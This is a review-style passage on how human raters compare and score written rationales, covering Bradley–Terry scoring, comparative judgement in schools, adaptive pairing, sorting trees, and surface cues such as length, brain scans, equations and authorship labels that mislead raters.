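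Comparing two rationales gives less information than scoring each one. A teacher can give an essay separate marks for logic and style, but a forced choice records only which text won, not whether either was good. If every team got the flying-licence problem wrong, one of their rationales would still come top. A rationale that wins 70% of its comparisons on one problem may also be worse than one that wins 50% on another, where the other rationales were better.

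A middling result is ambiguous too. In *CurmElo*, Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis (2021) ranked made-up words by how much people liked them, and they point out that a word in the middle might leave everyone indifferent, or might appeal to some people and put others off. They also reviewed earlier research comparing forced choice with rating scales, mostly from psychological testing, and the findings are mixed. Some studies found forced choice less biased but also less reliable. One found rating scales more valid for measuring people's motivation to achieve, while others found forced choice better at predicting real-world outcomes.

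### Turning choices into scores

The simplest score is the win rate. It works well if raters compare every pair equally often, or if researchers pick the pairs at random. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) found that counting wins did consistently better than a more elaborate method on three tasks with known answers, such as judging which of two piano notes is higher.

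Win rates can mislead when some rationales face stronger opponents than others. Take three rationales for the Linda puzzle: the plain proof, the polished argument for "cannot tell", and a lucky "yes" without a proper reason. Suppose raters make these choices:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and polished argument | 30 | Proof wins 18, polished argument wins 12 |
| Polished argument and lucky "yes" | 60 | Polished argument wins 48, lucky "yes" wins 12 |

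Nobody compares the proof with the lucky "yes". The polished argument wins 60 of its 90 comparisons (67%), while the proof wins 18 of its 30 (60%). The polished argument has the higher win rate, even though most raters who compared the two preferred the proof, because two thirds of its comparisons were against the lucky "yes", the weakest of the three rationales.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each rationale a strength, and the probability that rationale A beats rationale B is

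strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer finds the strengths at which each rationale's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Here, strengths of 6 for the proof, 4 for the polished argument and 1 for the lucky "yes" fit exactly. The proof should beat the polished argument 6 times in 10, which makes 18 wins in 30 comparisons. The polished argument should beat the lucky "yes" 4 times in 5, which makes 48 wins in 60. The model also predicts that the proof would beat the lucky "yes" 6 times in 7, or 86% of the time, although nobody compared that pair.

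Only the ratios between strengths matter. Strengths of 60, 40 and 10 would fit the same choices equally well, so a high strength means only that a rationale is better than the others it was compared with.

The idea behind the model comes from Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that researchers could place items on a single scale using only choices between pairs. He called this the law of comparative judgment. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) describes a common version of his model, in which each item has a fixed quality and people choose by the difference in quality between two items plus random noise. When two items are nearly equal, the noise often determines the choice, so the choices split almost evenly. More lopsided choices mean the items are further apart in quality. Thurstone's noise follows a bell curve. The Bradley–Terry model, from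 1952, uses a slightly different curve and usually gives very similar rankings.

### Choice accuracy as odds and as d′

These models offer two other ways to express choice accuracy. The novices' 62.2% is odds of 62.2 to 37.8, or about 1.65 to 1, in favour of the rationale behind the more accurate answer, and the experts' 74.4% is odds of about 2.9 to 1. In Bradley–Terry terms, the more accurate answer's rationale was typically 1.65 times as strong as its rival for novices and 2.9 times as strong for experts.

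Psychologists who study perception prefer a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory and is essentially a distance on Thurstone's scale. It is the average gap between a rater's impressions of the two rationales, divided by the standard deviation of a single impression. Since a choice depends on two impressions, the noise in their difference is √2 times as large, and choice accuracy is

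Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its middle. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The novices' d′ was about 0.44 and the experts' about 0.93.

On the rationales that both groups judged, the experts' d′ was 1.0 and the novices' was 0.58, a smaller gap than the twofold difference above. The novices' d′ varied by problem, from about 2.9 on the matrix to −0.5 on the second critical-reasoning problem, where they tended to prefer the wrong answer.

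The same formula gives a rough idea of how much comparison could gain by avoiding differences in raters' personal standards. Suppose raters as discerning as the experts scored the rationales instead, with a different rater for each text, and that their generosity and their impressions each varied with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the difference between two scores would then have a standard deviation of 2 instead of √2, and the rationale for the more accurate answer would get the higher score 68% of the time instead of 74%. If the same rater scored both texts by the same standard, scoring would in theory lose nothing, except when the two scores tied.

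### Both formats on the same items

In practice, scoring can lose much more than that. Shah and colleagues gave each of several tasks to 100 online workers and randomly assigned them to one of two versions. In the distance task, some workers estimated how far apart two cities were, while others saw two pairs of cities and said which pair was further apart. The researchers then turned the estimates into comparisons by checking which of two distances a worker had put higher, and counted the errors in both versions.

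| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when estimating | Median time, comparing | Median time, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

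If people compared two things by estimating each one and then comparing the numbers, both versions would have had about the same number of errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way. The time savings are partly due to the design, since each comparison covered two items and so people gave only about half as many answers.

Counting spelling mistakes was the only one of these tasks that involved reading text, and comparison helped less there than on most of the others. On three of the tasks, the researchers combined five workers' answers to estimate the true quantities. Comparisons gave the better ranking on all three, but direct estimates came marginally closer to the true numbers for spelling mistakes.

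In *Why rate when you could compare?*, Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018) found a smaller difference. They photographed 82 men and measured each man's grip strength. 56 students rated how strong each man looked, from 1 to 7, and chose the stronger-looking man in 82 pairs. Ratings correlated with grip strength at 0.40 and scores based on comparisons at 0.44, a gap that could be chance with so few photographs. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.96, so they contained almost the same information.

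The students decided faster when comparing (0.64 seconds on average) than when rating (1.0 seconds). They gave 82 answers in each format, but saw every man twice when comparing and once when rating. Unlike a second look at a photograph, which takes almost no time, rereading a long rationale may take a minute or more.

People may also like the results of comparison better. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), online workers judged ten paintings in three ways and then picked the ranking that best reflected their preferences. They picked the ranking based on pairwise choices 243 times and the one based on scores of any size they liked 98 times. However, the pairwise ranking took 45 choices instead of ten scores, and people can be wrong about the answer to a puzzle, whereas they are the authority on which paintings they like.

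Marcoci and colleagues have published their raters' choices, which provide half of the data needed for a direct test on rationales. The other half would come from new raters scoring the same 279 rationales, ideally for the same total number of hours, to see which format tracks accuracy better. Shah and colleagues recommend a small version of this test for any new task, trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

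### Marking essays by comparison

Schools have the longest experience of comparing written work. Thurstone had suggested using his method there, but *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work* (De Maeyer, van Daal and colleagues, 2023) dates its arrival in education to 2004, when Alastair Pollitt published "Let's stop marking exams". Examiners now compare essays on websites such as No More Marking, which use a statistical model to turn their choices into scores.

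Benton and Gallacher (*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, 2018) asked whether comparative judgement works because people are better at comparing than at marking. They used 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay, and 16 others had compared random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay. Scores from the comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments better than a single examiner's marks did. But almost half of this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted the marks for how harsh each examiner was and how widely their marks were spread.

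They then made artificial comparisons from the marks. For each pair of essays an examiner had compared, they counted the one a particular marker had given the higher mark as the winner. Scores from these artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as scores from the real ones. So the advantage of comparison came from combining many judgments and processing them well, and marks could supply those judgments just as easily.

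Examiners judged about four times as fast per essay when comparing. A comparison of two essays took 3.5 minutes, or 1.75 minutes per essay, while marking one essay took about 7 minutes by the researchers' rough estimate. But each essay was compared 13 times, which took about 23 minutes of examiners' time per essay, more than three times as long as marking it once.

The resulting scores are usually reliable. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. For each set, they split the judges at random into two groups and scored the items separately from each group's choices. The median correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.79, and it would have been higher if each group had made as many comparisons as the whole panel. They conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally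 enough, or about 1,000 for a set of 100 items.

But judges can agree partly because they share the wrong standards. In an experiment in De Maeyer and colleagues' collection, Chambers and Cunningham found that handwriting and missing answers influenced examiners' choices. Lesterhuis and colleagues found that people comparing argumentative texts paid attention to the same aspects but weighted some of them differently. Landrieu and colleagues found that scores from comparisons of argumentative texts correlated highly with scores from two ordinary kinds of marking. If that is also true of rationales, whatever misleads raters who compare them will probably mislead raters who score them.

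### How the choice of pairs can inflate reliability

Comparing an excellent essay with a very poor one usually adds little information, because the result is predictable. Adaptive pairing therefore matches essays that earlier results suggest are similar in quality. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners rank 564 geography essays this way and reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

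Figures like this may be much too high. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

The usual statistic, scale separation reliability, is

(variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical error of 0.6, this comes to (4 − 0.36)/4, or 0.91. Anything that spreads out the scores without increasing the estimated error makes them look more reliable. With a standard deviation of 3 and the same error, it would be 0.96.

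Adaptive pairing can spread out the scores through luck alone. Suppose judges toss a coin for every pair. After the first round, winners meet winners and losers meet losers. An essay that wins again has beaten a previous winner, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it more credit than for beating a random opponent. After several rounds, the essays seem to be ranked from best to worst. Those at the top rarely meet those at the bottom, so few results can show that they are equal.

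Real examiners produced a similar pattern. A third group of examiners had compared Benton and Gallacher's 150 essays using adaptive pairing. Reliability was 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, but the scores from random pairs predicted the pupils' other results better. Kinnear and colleagues found a smaller gap in reliability across studies with broadly similar numbers of comparisons per item, with an average of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that Swiss tournaments, which also pair winners with winners, make the bias worse, and reports that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive in response to these concerns.

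### Fewer comparisons with a sorting tree

Comparing every pair of *n* rationales takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 136 for 17 rationales, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Marcoci and colleagues tried to reduce the number with an AVL tree, a sorting method that Adelson-Velsky and Landis published in 1962. It relies on transitivity to skip comparisons whose results should follow from earlier ones.

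Suppose the tree already contains seven rationales, from A (the best) to G (the worst). D is at the top, B and F are on the level below, and A, C, E and G are at the bottom. A new rationale, X, starts at the top and works its way down:

1. A rater compares X with D and prefers D, so X belongs somewhere below D in the ranking.
2. A rater compares X with F, the middle of the remaining three, and prefers X. X must therefore be between D and F.
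3. A rater compares X with E and prefers E, so X goes between E and F.

This takes three comparisons instead of seven, and doubling the number of rationales in the tree adds only about one more. A simpler tree could become lopsided. If rationales arrived in order from best to worst, each would go below the previous one, and raters would have to compare each new rationale with all the earlier ones. In an AVL tree, the program rearranges the branches whenever one side becomes more than a level deeper than the other, which requires no extra choices from raters.

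Sorting *n* rationales this way takes roughly *n* log₂ *n* comparisons. Marcoci and colleagues calculate that 100 rationales would need about 1,993 judgments with a tree, compared with 4,950 for all pairs, but the first figure counts three raters per comparison and the second only one. With one rater per comparison, the tree would take about 664 judgments.

They chose these two figures because the two designs reproduced the full ranking, based on all raters and all pairs, about equally well on the nine problems where they tested the tree. The average rank correlation was 0.92 for one novice judging all pairs and 0.91 for three novices using a tree. It fell to 0.58 for one novice using a tree. The results for experts were similar. With a tree, the correlation was 0.94 for two experts and 0.47 for one, and as low as 0.17 for one expert on the syllogisms.

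A single rater does so badly because the tree gives few chances to correct a mistake. One wrong choice at the top sends a rationale into the wrong half of the ranking, and the rater never compares it with the other half again. With 17 rationales, placing a new one takes about four comparisons. If a rater goes against the group's order one time in five, the chance of getting all four right is only 41%. When raters compare all pairs, each rationale is compared 16 times, so a few mistakes matter much less.

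These correlations show how well the tree reproduces the raters' own ranking, so a tree with a correlation of 1 would also reproduce every mistake the raters share. The reduction in comparisons for large sets is a projection, since no problem in the study had more than 18 rationales. Choosing pairs at random and fitting the Bradley–Terry model might need as few comparisons as the tree, but nobody seems to have tested the two methods against each other on rationales. For 100 rationales, Kinnear and colleagues' guideline gives about 1,000 comparisons. Using each rationale in 41 comparisons, the number recommended in a simulation study in De Maeyer and colleagues' collection, would take about 2,050.

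### Scoring first and comparing later

Researchers who only want to find the few best rationales don't need a complete ranking. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines the two formats for this purpose. Raters give some items a thumbs up or thumbs down and compare others in pairs. After each answer, a program chooses the next question, taking into account how accurate and costly each kind of question is.

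Quick ratings are more useful at the start, when a random comparison might well be between two of the worst items. Once the program has roughly identified the good items, it can request more comparisons among them, because a thumbs up for each of two good items doesn't show which is better. It focuses on items near the cut-off, where a mistake is most likely to let in the wrong item or leave out the right one.

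The program also updates its estimates of items that raters haven't just compared. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, and B then beats C, the program raises its estimate of A and lowers its estimate of D. In simulations, the method did substantially better than the few existing alternatives.

The simulations assume that every item has a true quality and that raters' answers reflect it, with some noise. For rationales, that quality would be whatever raters respond to, which may have little to do with accuracy. In the forecasting tournament, ratings were useful mainly for spotting the worst rationales, so carefully comparing the rest might not find the most accurate answer.

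## What makes a weak rationale look strong?

Raters can rank rationales consistently and still be responding to the wrong qualities. Researchers look for misleading features in two ways. Some check which features of rationales correlate with raters' preferences and which correlate with accuracy. These correlations can't show that a feature caused raters to prefer a rationale, because features often occur together (a long text usually contains more facts, for example). Other researchers experiment by changing one feature of a text, keeping its reasoning the same, and checking whether readers judge it differently.

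### What the winning rationales had in common

Marcoci and colleagues analysed the wording of the 148 rationales that both their experts and novices had judged. They scored each text on 121 measures. Most came from LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as emotion and money. Others measured how far a text weighs opposing views ("however") or adds supporting reasons ("in addition"), which the researchers call elaboration. They also used the forecasting studies' program for detecting comparison classes.

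Of the measures of wording, word count had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.27, compared with 0.34 for the novices' win rates and 0.41 for the experts'. The formula that converted the forecasting correlations into choices gives rough estimates of how often each method would pick correctly: 59% for always choosing the longer text, 61% for following the novices' win rates, and 63% for following the experts'. All three are probably too low, since the novices actually chose correctly 66% of the time on these rationales. But on these problems, choosing the longer text would have worked nearly as well as asking novices.

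The researchers then used LASSO, a kind of regression that drops features that add little to a prediction. They fitted it three times, to predict the novices' win rates, the experts' win rates and answer accuracy.

| Predicted | Features that counted in favour | Features that counted against |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' win rates | Comparison classes, elaboration | None |
| Experts' win rates | Comparison classes, elaboration, weighing and connecting perspectives, words about memory, negative tone, "ipron" | Words about motion and feeling |
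| Accuracy | Comparison classes, conjunctions, emotion, money, internet slang | "We" and "us", words about ethnicity and feeling |

The article describes "ipron" as first-person pronouns, such as "I" and "me", but in LIWC it means impersonal pronouns, such as "it" and "that". The result is therefore not evidence that experts favoured writers who talked about themselves.

The use of comparison classes positively predicted both groups' choices and accuracy. Elaboration also helped to predict both groups' choices but dropped out of the model for accuracy, so it may win preferences without a matching gain in accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, though, because elaboration had a small weight, and more elaborate rationales did tend to have better answers when the researchers looked at elaboration alone.

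Raters may still have been influenced by length, even though all three models dropped word count. Word count and the comparison-class score had a correlation of 0.72, so adding one to a model that already included the other would have improved it little. Some of the remaining features are probably specific to this collection. It's hard to see why slang such as "btw", for example, would be a sign of good reasoning in general. When the researchers trained the models on some problems and tested them on others, the models had trouble predicting accuracy as well as word count did, and the one trained on accuracy did worst.

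### Irrelevant brain scans

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. A good explanation is that people have trouble switching to somebody else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. A bad explanation is that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. Adding that brain scans trace the curse to circuitry in the frontal lobe makes the bad explanation sound more scientific, but it still doesn't explain why the mistake happens.

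*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2008 experiments that introduced this example. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class gave to bad explanations. It did not raise the ratings that 48 neuroscience experts gave to bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

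The added sentences also made the explanations longer, so readers might have been responding to length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the two effects in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* by padding some explanations with empty wording about psychology and shortening some of those that mentioned the brain. Students and online workers then rated the explanations from −3 to 3. Good explanations scored 0.71 higher on average than bad ones, which were circular. Irrelevant neuroscience added 0.23 and extra length added 0.22, each about a third of that difference, and neither effect depended on the other.

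In their second experiment, 255 people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and either chose the more satisfying one or answered that the two were equal, which is close to a forced choice between rationales. They picked the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. Picking at random among the three options would give 33%.

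If the people who answered "equal" had been forced to choose and had picked at random, choice accuracy in this last condition would be between 52% and 76%, depending on how many of them there were. The drop came mostly from the undergraduates. One student preferred an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff".

Weisberg and colleagues also tested whether technical terms caused the effect. The terms didn't seem to be the cause, since a plain mention of brain scans raised ratings about as much as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe" did.

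The effect is modest and doesn't appear everywhere. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own classes, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated versions of the curse-of-knowledge example on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's. In their online study of 430 people, neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

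### An equation that means nothing

Mathematics can have a similar effect. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two published studies from their abstracts. One study was about food sharing among foragers and the other was about the job prospects of former prisoners. For each participant, one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence contained an equation whose symbols had nothing to do with either study.

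The abstract with the equation scored an average of 4.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. That is small compared with the standard deviation of people's ratings, which was 21 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 59% of participants would have preferred the abstract with the equation.

The equation's advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, and 13.9 among the 31 people with degrees in other fields, such as education. Among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, it was −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. The equation impressed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as people who had read 10 to 100.

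Eriksson tested the effect of the equation experimentally, but the difference between fields is only a correlation, and Eriksson acknowledges that something other than mathematical training may explain it. Still, both this study and the neuroscience experiments suggest that people are more easily impressed by material they can't evaluate. For this reason, some of the novices might well have been impressed by the wrong answer to the flying-licence problem that included Bayes' theorem and a list of defined symbols.

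### Who is supposed to have written it

Raters may also judge a rationale by who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people in the United States judge the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. In one, for example, the writer argued that people in Nepal should keep fearing snakes because this fear has saved lives for so long. The researchers told participants at random that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or told them nothing about the source. Humans had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

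On a five-point scale, fallacious comments scored 2.40 with no label and 3.35 when labeled as human-written. The label "Human with AI assistance" raised the score about as much, to 3.37, while the two labels that put the AI first made little difference. Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label, so the human label shrank the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5.

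This is a very large effect for a label, and a replication would be useful. Readers without a label could easily have assumed that a person wrote the comments, yet oddly they judged the fallacies as harshly as readers who thought an AI did. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the human labels encouraged people to rely on quick impressions, and those groups did finish sooner, in about 25 minutes instead of 28. They were no less confident in their judgments.

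Each participant saw the same label on every comment. In a forced choice, a label shared by both rationales can't directly favour either, but it will still lower choice accuracy if it makes readers more lenient towards fallacies without changing how they judge sound arguments.

### Hearing one side

The experiments so far added something irrelevant to a text, but a rationale can also mislead just by giving reasons for its answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, half about social situations and half about general common sense. For each question they kept the right answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o, an LLM, wrote a short rationale for each answer and another against it. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both rationales.

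| Rationales shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | General: right answer | General: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

A rationale in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered the average rating of right answers, by 0.26 on the social questions and 0.44 on the general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can make it seem less certain. People normally say only as much as they need to, so a writer who argues that an obvious answer is "plausible" may seem to imply that it is only plausible.

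The comparison of right and wrong answers is the most relevant to forced choice, where each answer comes with a rationale in its favour. Without rationales, right answers led by 1.76 points on the social questions and 1.94 on the general ones. With a rationale in favour of each answer, they led by only 1.03 and 1.05. Readers still preferred the right answers on average, but the rationales removed nearly half of their lead. Adding the case against each answer restored some of the lead on the general questions (1.46) but not on the social ones (0.97).

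The ratings without rationales came from an earlier study with different raters, so some of the change could reflect differences between the groups. The comparison between rationales for and against an answer doesn't have this problem, and it shows a clear effect. Wrong answers to the social questions scored 2.81 after an argument for them and 1.85 after an argument against. The "right" answer to these questions is just the one that most people find most plausible, so readers might be harder to sway on questions with a provable answer.

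Other experiments also found that explanations written by LLMs can make readers more trusting without making their judgments much more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an LLM's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a small study, 28 people predicted how an LLM would answer related questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

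Length doesn't always have this effect. In the experiment on everyday questions, a rationale's length was almost unrelated to how far it shifted the ratings. That result is correlational, since the researchers didn't vary length deliberately.

### Saying what is wrong with the alternative

*Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024) examines what makes some rationales more persuasive than others. Nine LLMs chose the better of two debate arguments and justified their choices. The researchers removed justifications that were incoherent or merely repeated the chosen argument, and online workers then compared the rest in pairs.

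The most persuasive rationales tended to explain what was wrong with the argument they rejected. Length was the next best predictor of persuasiveness, and new information was the weakest. Among rationales of similar length, only criticism of the rejected argument was significantly more common in the persuasive group. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the stamp-collector problem, where children with the right answer often abandoned it when they couldn't explain the mistake in the other one.

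The LLMs that most often picked the argument people had rated higher were not reliably the most persuasive. Elaraby and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasiveness involves more than accuracy, but only seven LLMs remained in this comparison. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a fairly strong link. The workers also compared only rationales that defended the same choice, so their preferences can't show whether persuasive rationales tend to support worse answers.

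The researchers then tried to make one of the weaker LLMs more persuasive by telling it to write two sentences supporting the argument it had chosen and two against the other. Its average rank rose from 4.31 to 6.65, where 9 is the most persuasive, though it was no better at judging arguments than before. This time GPT-4, another LLM, did the ranking. The result shows how easily a writer can add a feature that readers reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of criticizing the alternative, because the instruction changed both the length and the content of the rationales.

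### When a surface cue is good evidence

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists several preferences like these, including those for longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an empty label for the thing they explain. Psychologists often treat such preferences as errors, but a rater who relies on these cues isn't always making a mistake. A long, detailed rationale takes work to write, and someone who answers an objection has at least thought of it. A rater who can't follow the reasoning, or has no time to, may do better by looking for signs of this work than by guessing.

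*The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, by the neuroscientists Farah and Hook, reports little evidence that pictures of the brain unduly influence people. Earlier research had suggested that such pictures make scientific claims more convincing than they should be. Farah and Hook reply that a picture may persuade people because of the information it conveys, which would be reasonable.

The experiments described above can't settle whether it is reasonable to use a cue in ordinary life. They show that the cue sways readers by adding it to texts regardless of their quality, so it is worthless as evidence within the experiment. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that their labels carried no useful information, whereas knowing the source of a real argument sometimes helps. Even a reader who has learned from experience that careful authors tend to use equations would fail Eriksson's test.

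Whether a cue helps depends on the pool of rationales. Under Hahn's ratio for the strength of evidence, a cue favours a rationale to the extent that it is more common among rationales for right answers than among rationales for wrong ones. On the puzzles, rationales for right answers tended to be longer. This was not so for single forecasts, but raters still favoured longer rationales there.

A cue can also stop working when writers learn that raters reward it. Suppose that 60% of rationales for right answers reply to an objection, but only 30% of those for wrong answers do. A rater who doesn't judge the arguments compares one of each and picks the one that replies to an objection, tossing a coin if both or neither do. In 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, only the rationale for the right answer replies to an objection, and in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, only the rationale for the wrong answer does. The rater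 tosses a coin on the other 46% and gets half of them right, so choice accuracy is 42% + 23% = 65%, which is better than the novices' overall result.

Now suppose the writers learn which rationales raters prefer. Their answers stay the same, but some who had left out objections start to include them.

| Who adds a reply to an objection | Right answers with a reply | Wrong answers with a reply | Choice accuracy |
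|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| Half of the writers without one | 80% | 65% | 57.5% |
| All of the writers without one | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Most of those with wrong answers, and nobody else | 60% | 90% | 35% |

The result in the last row could occur if writers who have a sound proof see no need to add anything, while those with a weak case look for ways to strengthen it. Raters who relied on the cue would then do worse than chance. Relying on a cue is less risky for raters who can sometimes follow the reasoning. If a rater judges correctly from the reasoning in 30% of pairs and uses the cue only for the rest, choice accuracy starts at about 76%, falls to 65% when everyone includes a reply, and is still about 55% in the last row.

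Something like this seems to have happened in the forecasting tournament, where judging forecasters by a checklist made their rationales longer but hardly improved their forecasts. Training an AI system on people's preferences creates a similar incentive.

Some cues are harder to fake than others. Anyone can add length, an equation or a sentence that begins "Some will object", but correctly explaining the mistake in a rival answer is much harder, because the writer has to find the mistake first. The polished rationale for "cannot tell" in the Linda puzzle could easily include a reply to its critics: "Some will answer yes, but they are assuming that they know whether Linda is married." This reply is false, since the proof works whether Linda is married or not, but a rater who only notices that the rationale answers an objection, without checking the reply against the proof, will count it in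 the rationale's favour.

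## How does the wording of the instructions change the result?

Wording probably matters, but the studies discussed here can't show how much, because none of them compared raters' choice accuracy under different instructions for the same pairs of rationales. But researchers have tried to measure the quality of arguments with quite different questions, and there is some evidence on how well raters distinguish between these questions.

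Marcoci and colleagues asked which team "justified their answer best". This is the only question in the table below that researchers tested against known answers. The others concern debatable topics, such as flu vaccination, that have no answer key. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, had people judge arguments one at a time. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, asked three separate questions about pairs of arguments.

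| Question | Texts | Pairs | Raters | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which team "justified their answer best"? | 279 rationales for puzzles | 1,915 | 3 novices per pair; 2 experts on some problems | 0.41 novices, 0.62 experts |
| Which argument is "more convincing"? | 1,052 arguments from debate websites | 16,081 | 5 per pair | Not reported |
| "Which one would you rather use? Which one is more convincing?" | 1,884 sentences of evidence from Wikipedia | 5,697 | 10 per pair | 0.33 |
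| Which argument "would have been preferred by most people"? | About 6,300 short arguments | About 14,000 | About 16 per pair | 0.42 |
| Would you recommend using this argument "as is" in a speech? | 30,497 short arguments | None | 10 per argument | 0.12 |
| Which has "the better logical structure", which "the better style of speech", and which is "more useful in a debate"? | 1,271 arguments from debate websites | 13,952 per question | 1 per pair | Cannot be calculated |

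The last column isn't a reliable way to rank the questions, because the studies also differed in other ways. The texts ranged from single sentences to rationales of several hundred words, and some researchers removed raters who disagreed with the rest. Toledo and colleagues, who asked what most people would prefer, discarded the judgments of anyone whose average kappa with other raters was below 0.15. Gleize and colleagues, who used the Wikipedia sentences, set the limit at 0.1. Removing such raters raises the average agreement of those who remain, whatever question they were asked.

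### What a rater could reasonably answer

The Linda puzzle shows how much the questions differ. Suppose a rater finds the polished "cannot tell" rationale more convincing than the plain proof. If the question is which text is more convincing, picking that rationale is a truthful answer, even though its argument fails.

Habernal and Gurevych tried to keep raters' opinions out of their judgments by telling them to be objective and not to judge whether the proposition was true, and by pairing only arguments for the same side of a debate. The instruction not to judge truth makes sense when the topic is whether schools should require physical education, but it would be risky for a puzzle, where a rater who notices that an answer is false has a good reason to look for the mistake in its rationale.

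Gleize and colleagues asked raters two questions at once. Raters had to imagine a conversation in which they could give only one piece of evidence, and say which they would rather use and which was more convincing. Marcoci and colleagues' conference paper describes this as a question about the strength of evidence, but the question doesn't use the word "strength". Someone might find a technical finding more convincing but prefer to use a simpler one that listeners would understand. Raters could make only one choice, so the researcher can't tell which question they were answering.

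Toledo and colleagues asked raters to predict other people's preferences. A rater who understands the Linda proof but knows that most people get the puzzle wrong might correctly predict that most people would prefer the polished rationale. On pairs like this one, knowing more about other people would lower a rater's choice accuracy. Asking for predictions is useful to a company that wants to know which arguments people will like, and Toledo and colleagues were working on a service that builds a case from arguments sent in by the public.

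The question about speeches brings in the quality of the writing. Gretz and colleagues asked whether raters would recommend that a friend use the argument unchanged, regardless of their own opinion. One argument for subsidising student loans, with "excellent" misspelled and other errors in its grammar, scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. (It also gave almost no reason for the subsidy, so the spelling may not be to blame.)

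To find out what the scores reflected, Gretz and colleagues had three experts rate 100 of the arguments on ten dimensions of quality, each on a scale from 1 to 3. The top and bottom fifths of the arguments differed most on whether the argument helped to settle the issue (a gap of 0.72), followed by whether it was persuasive (0.64). But the researchers had left out five dimensions that might have mattered just as much, including credibility, emotional appeal and appropriateness of style.

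The question about logical structure comes closest of Gienapp and colleagues' three to measuring quality of reasoning, but a well-structured argument can still go wrong. The team that misapplied Bayes' theorem to the flying-licence problem set out its steps in a sensible order, so a rater might justifiably say that its rationale had the better structure but the worse reasoning.

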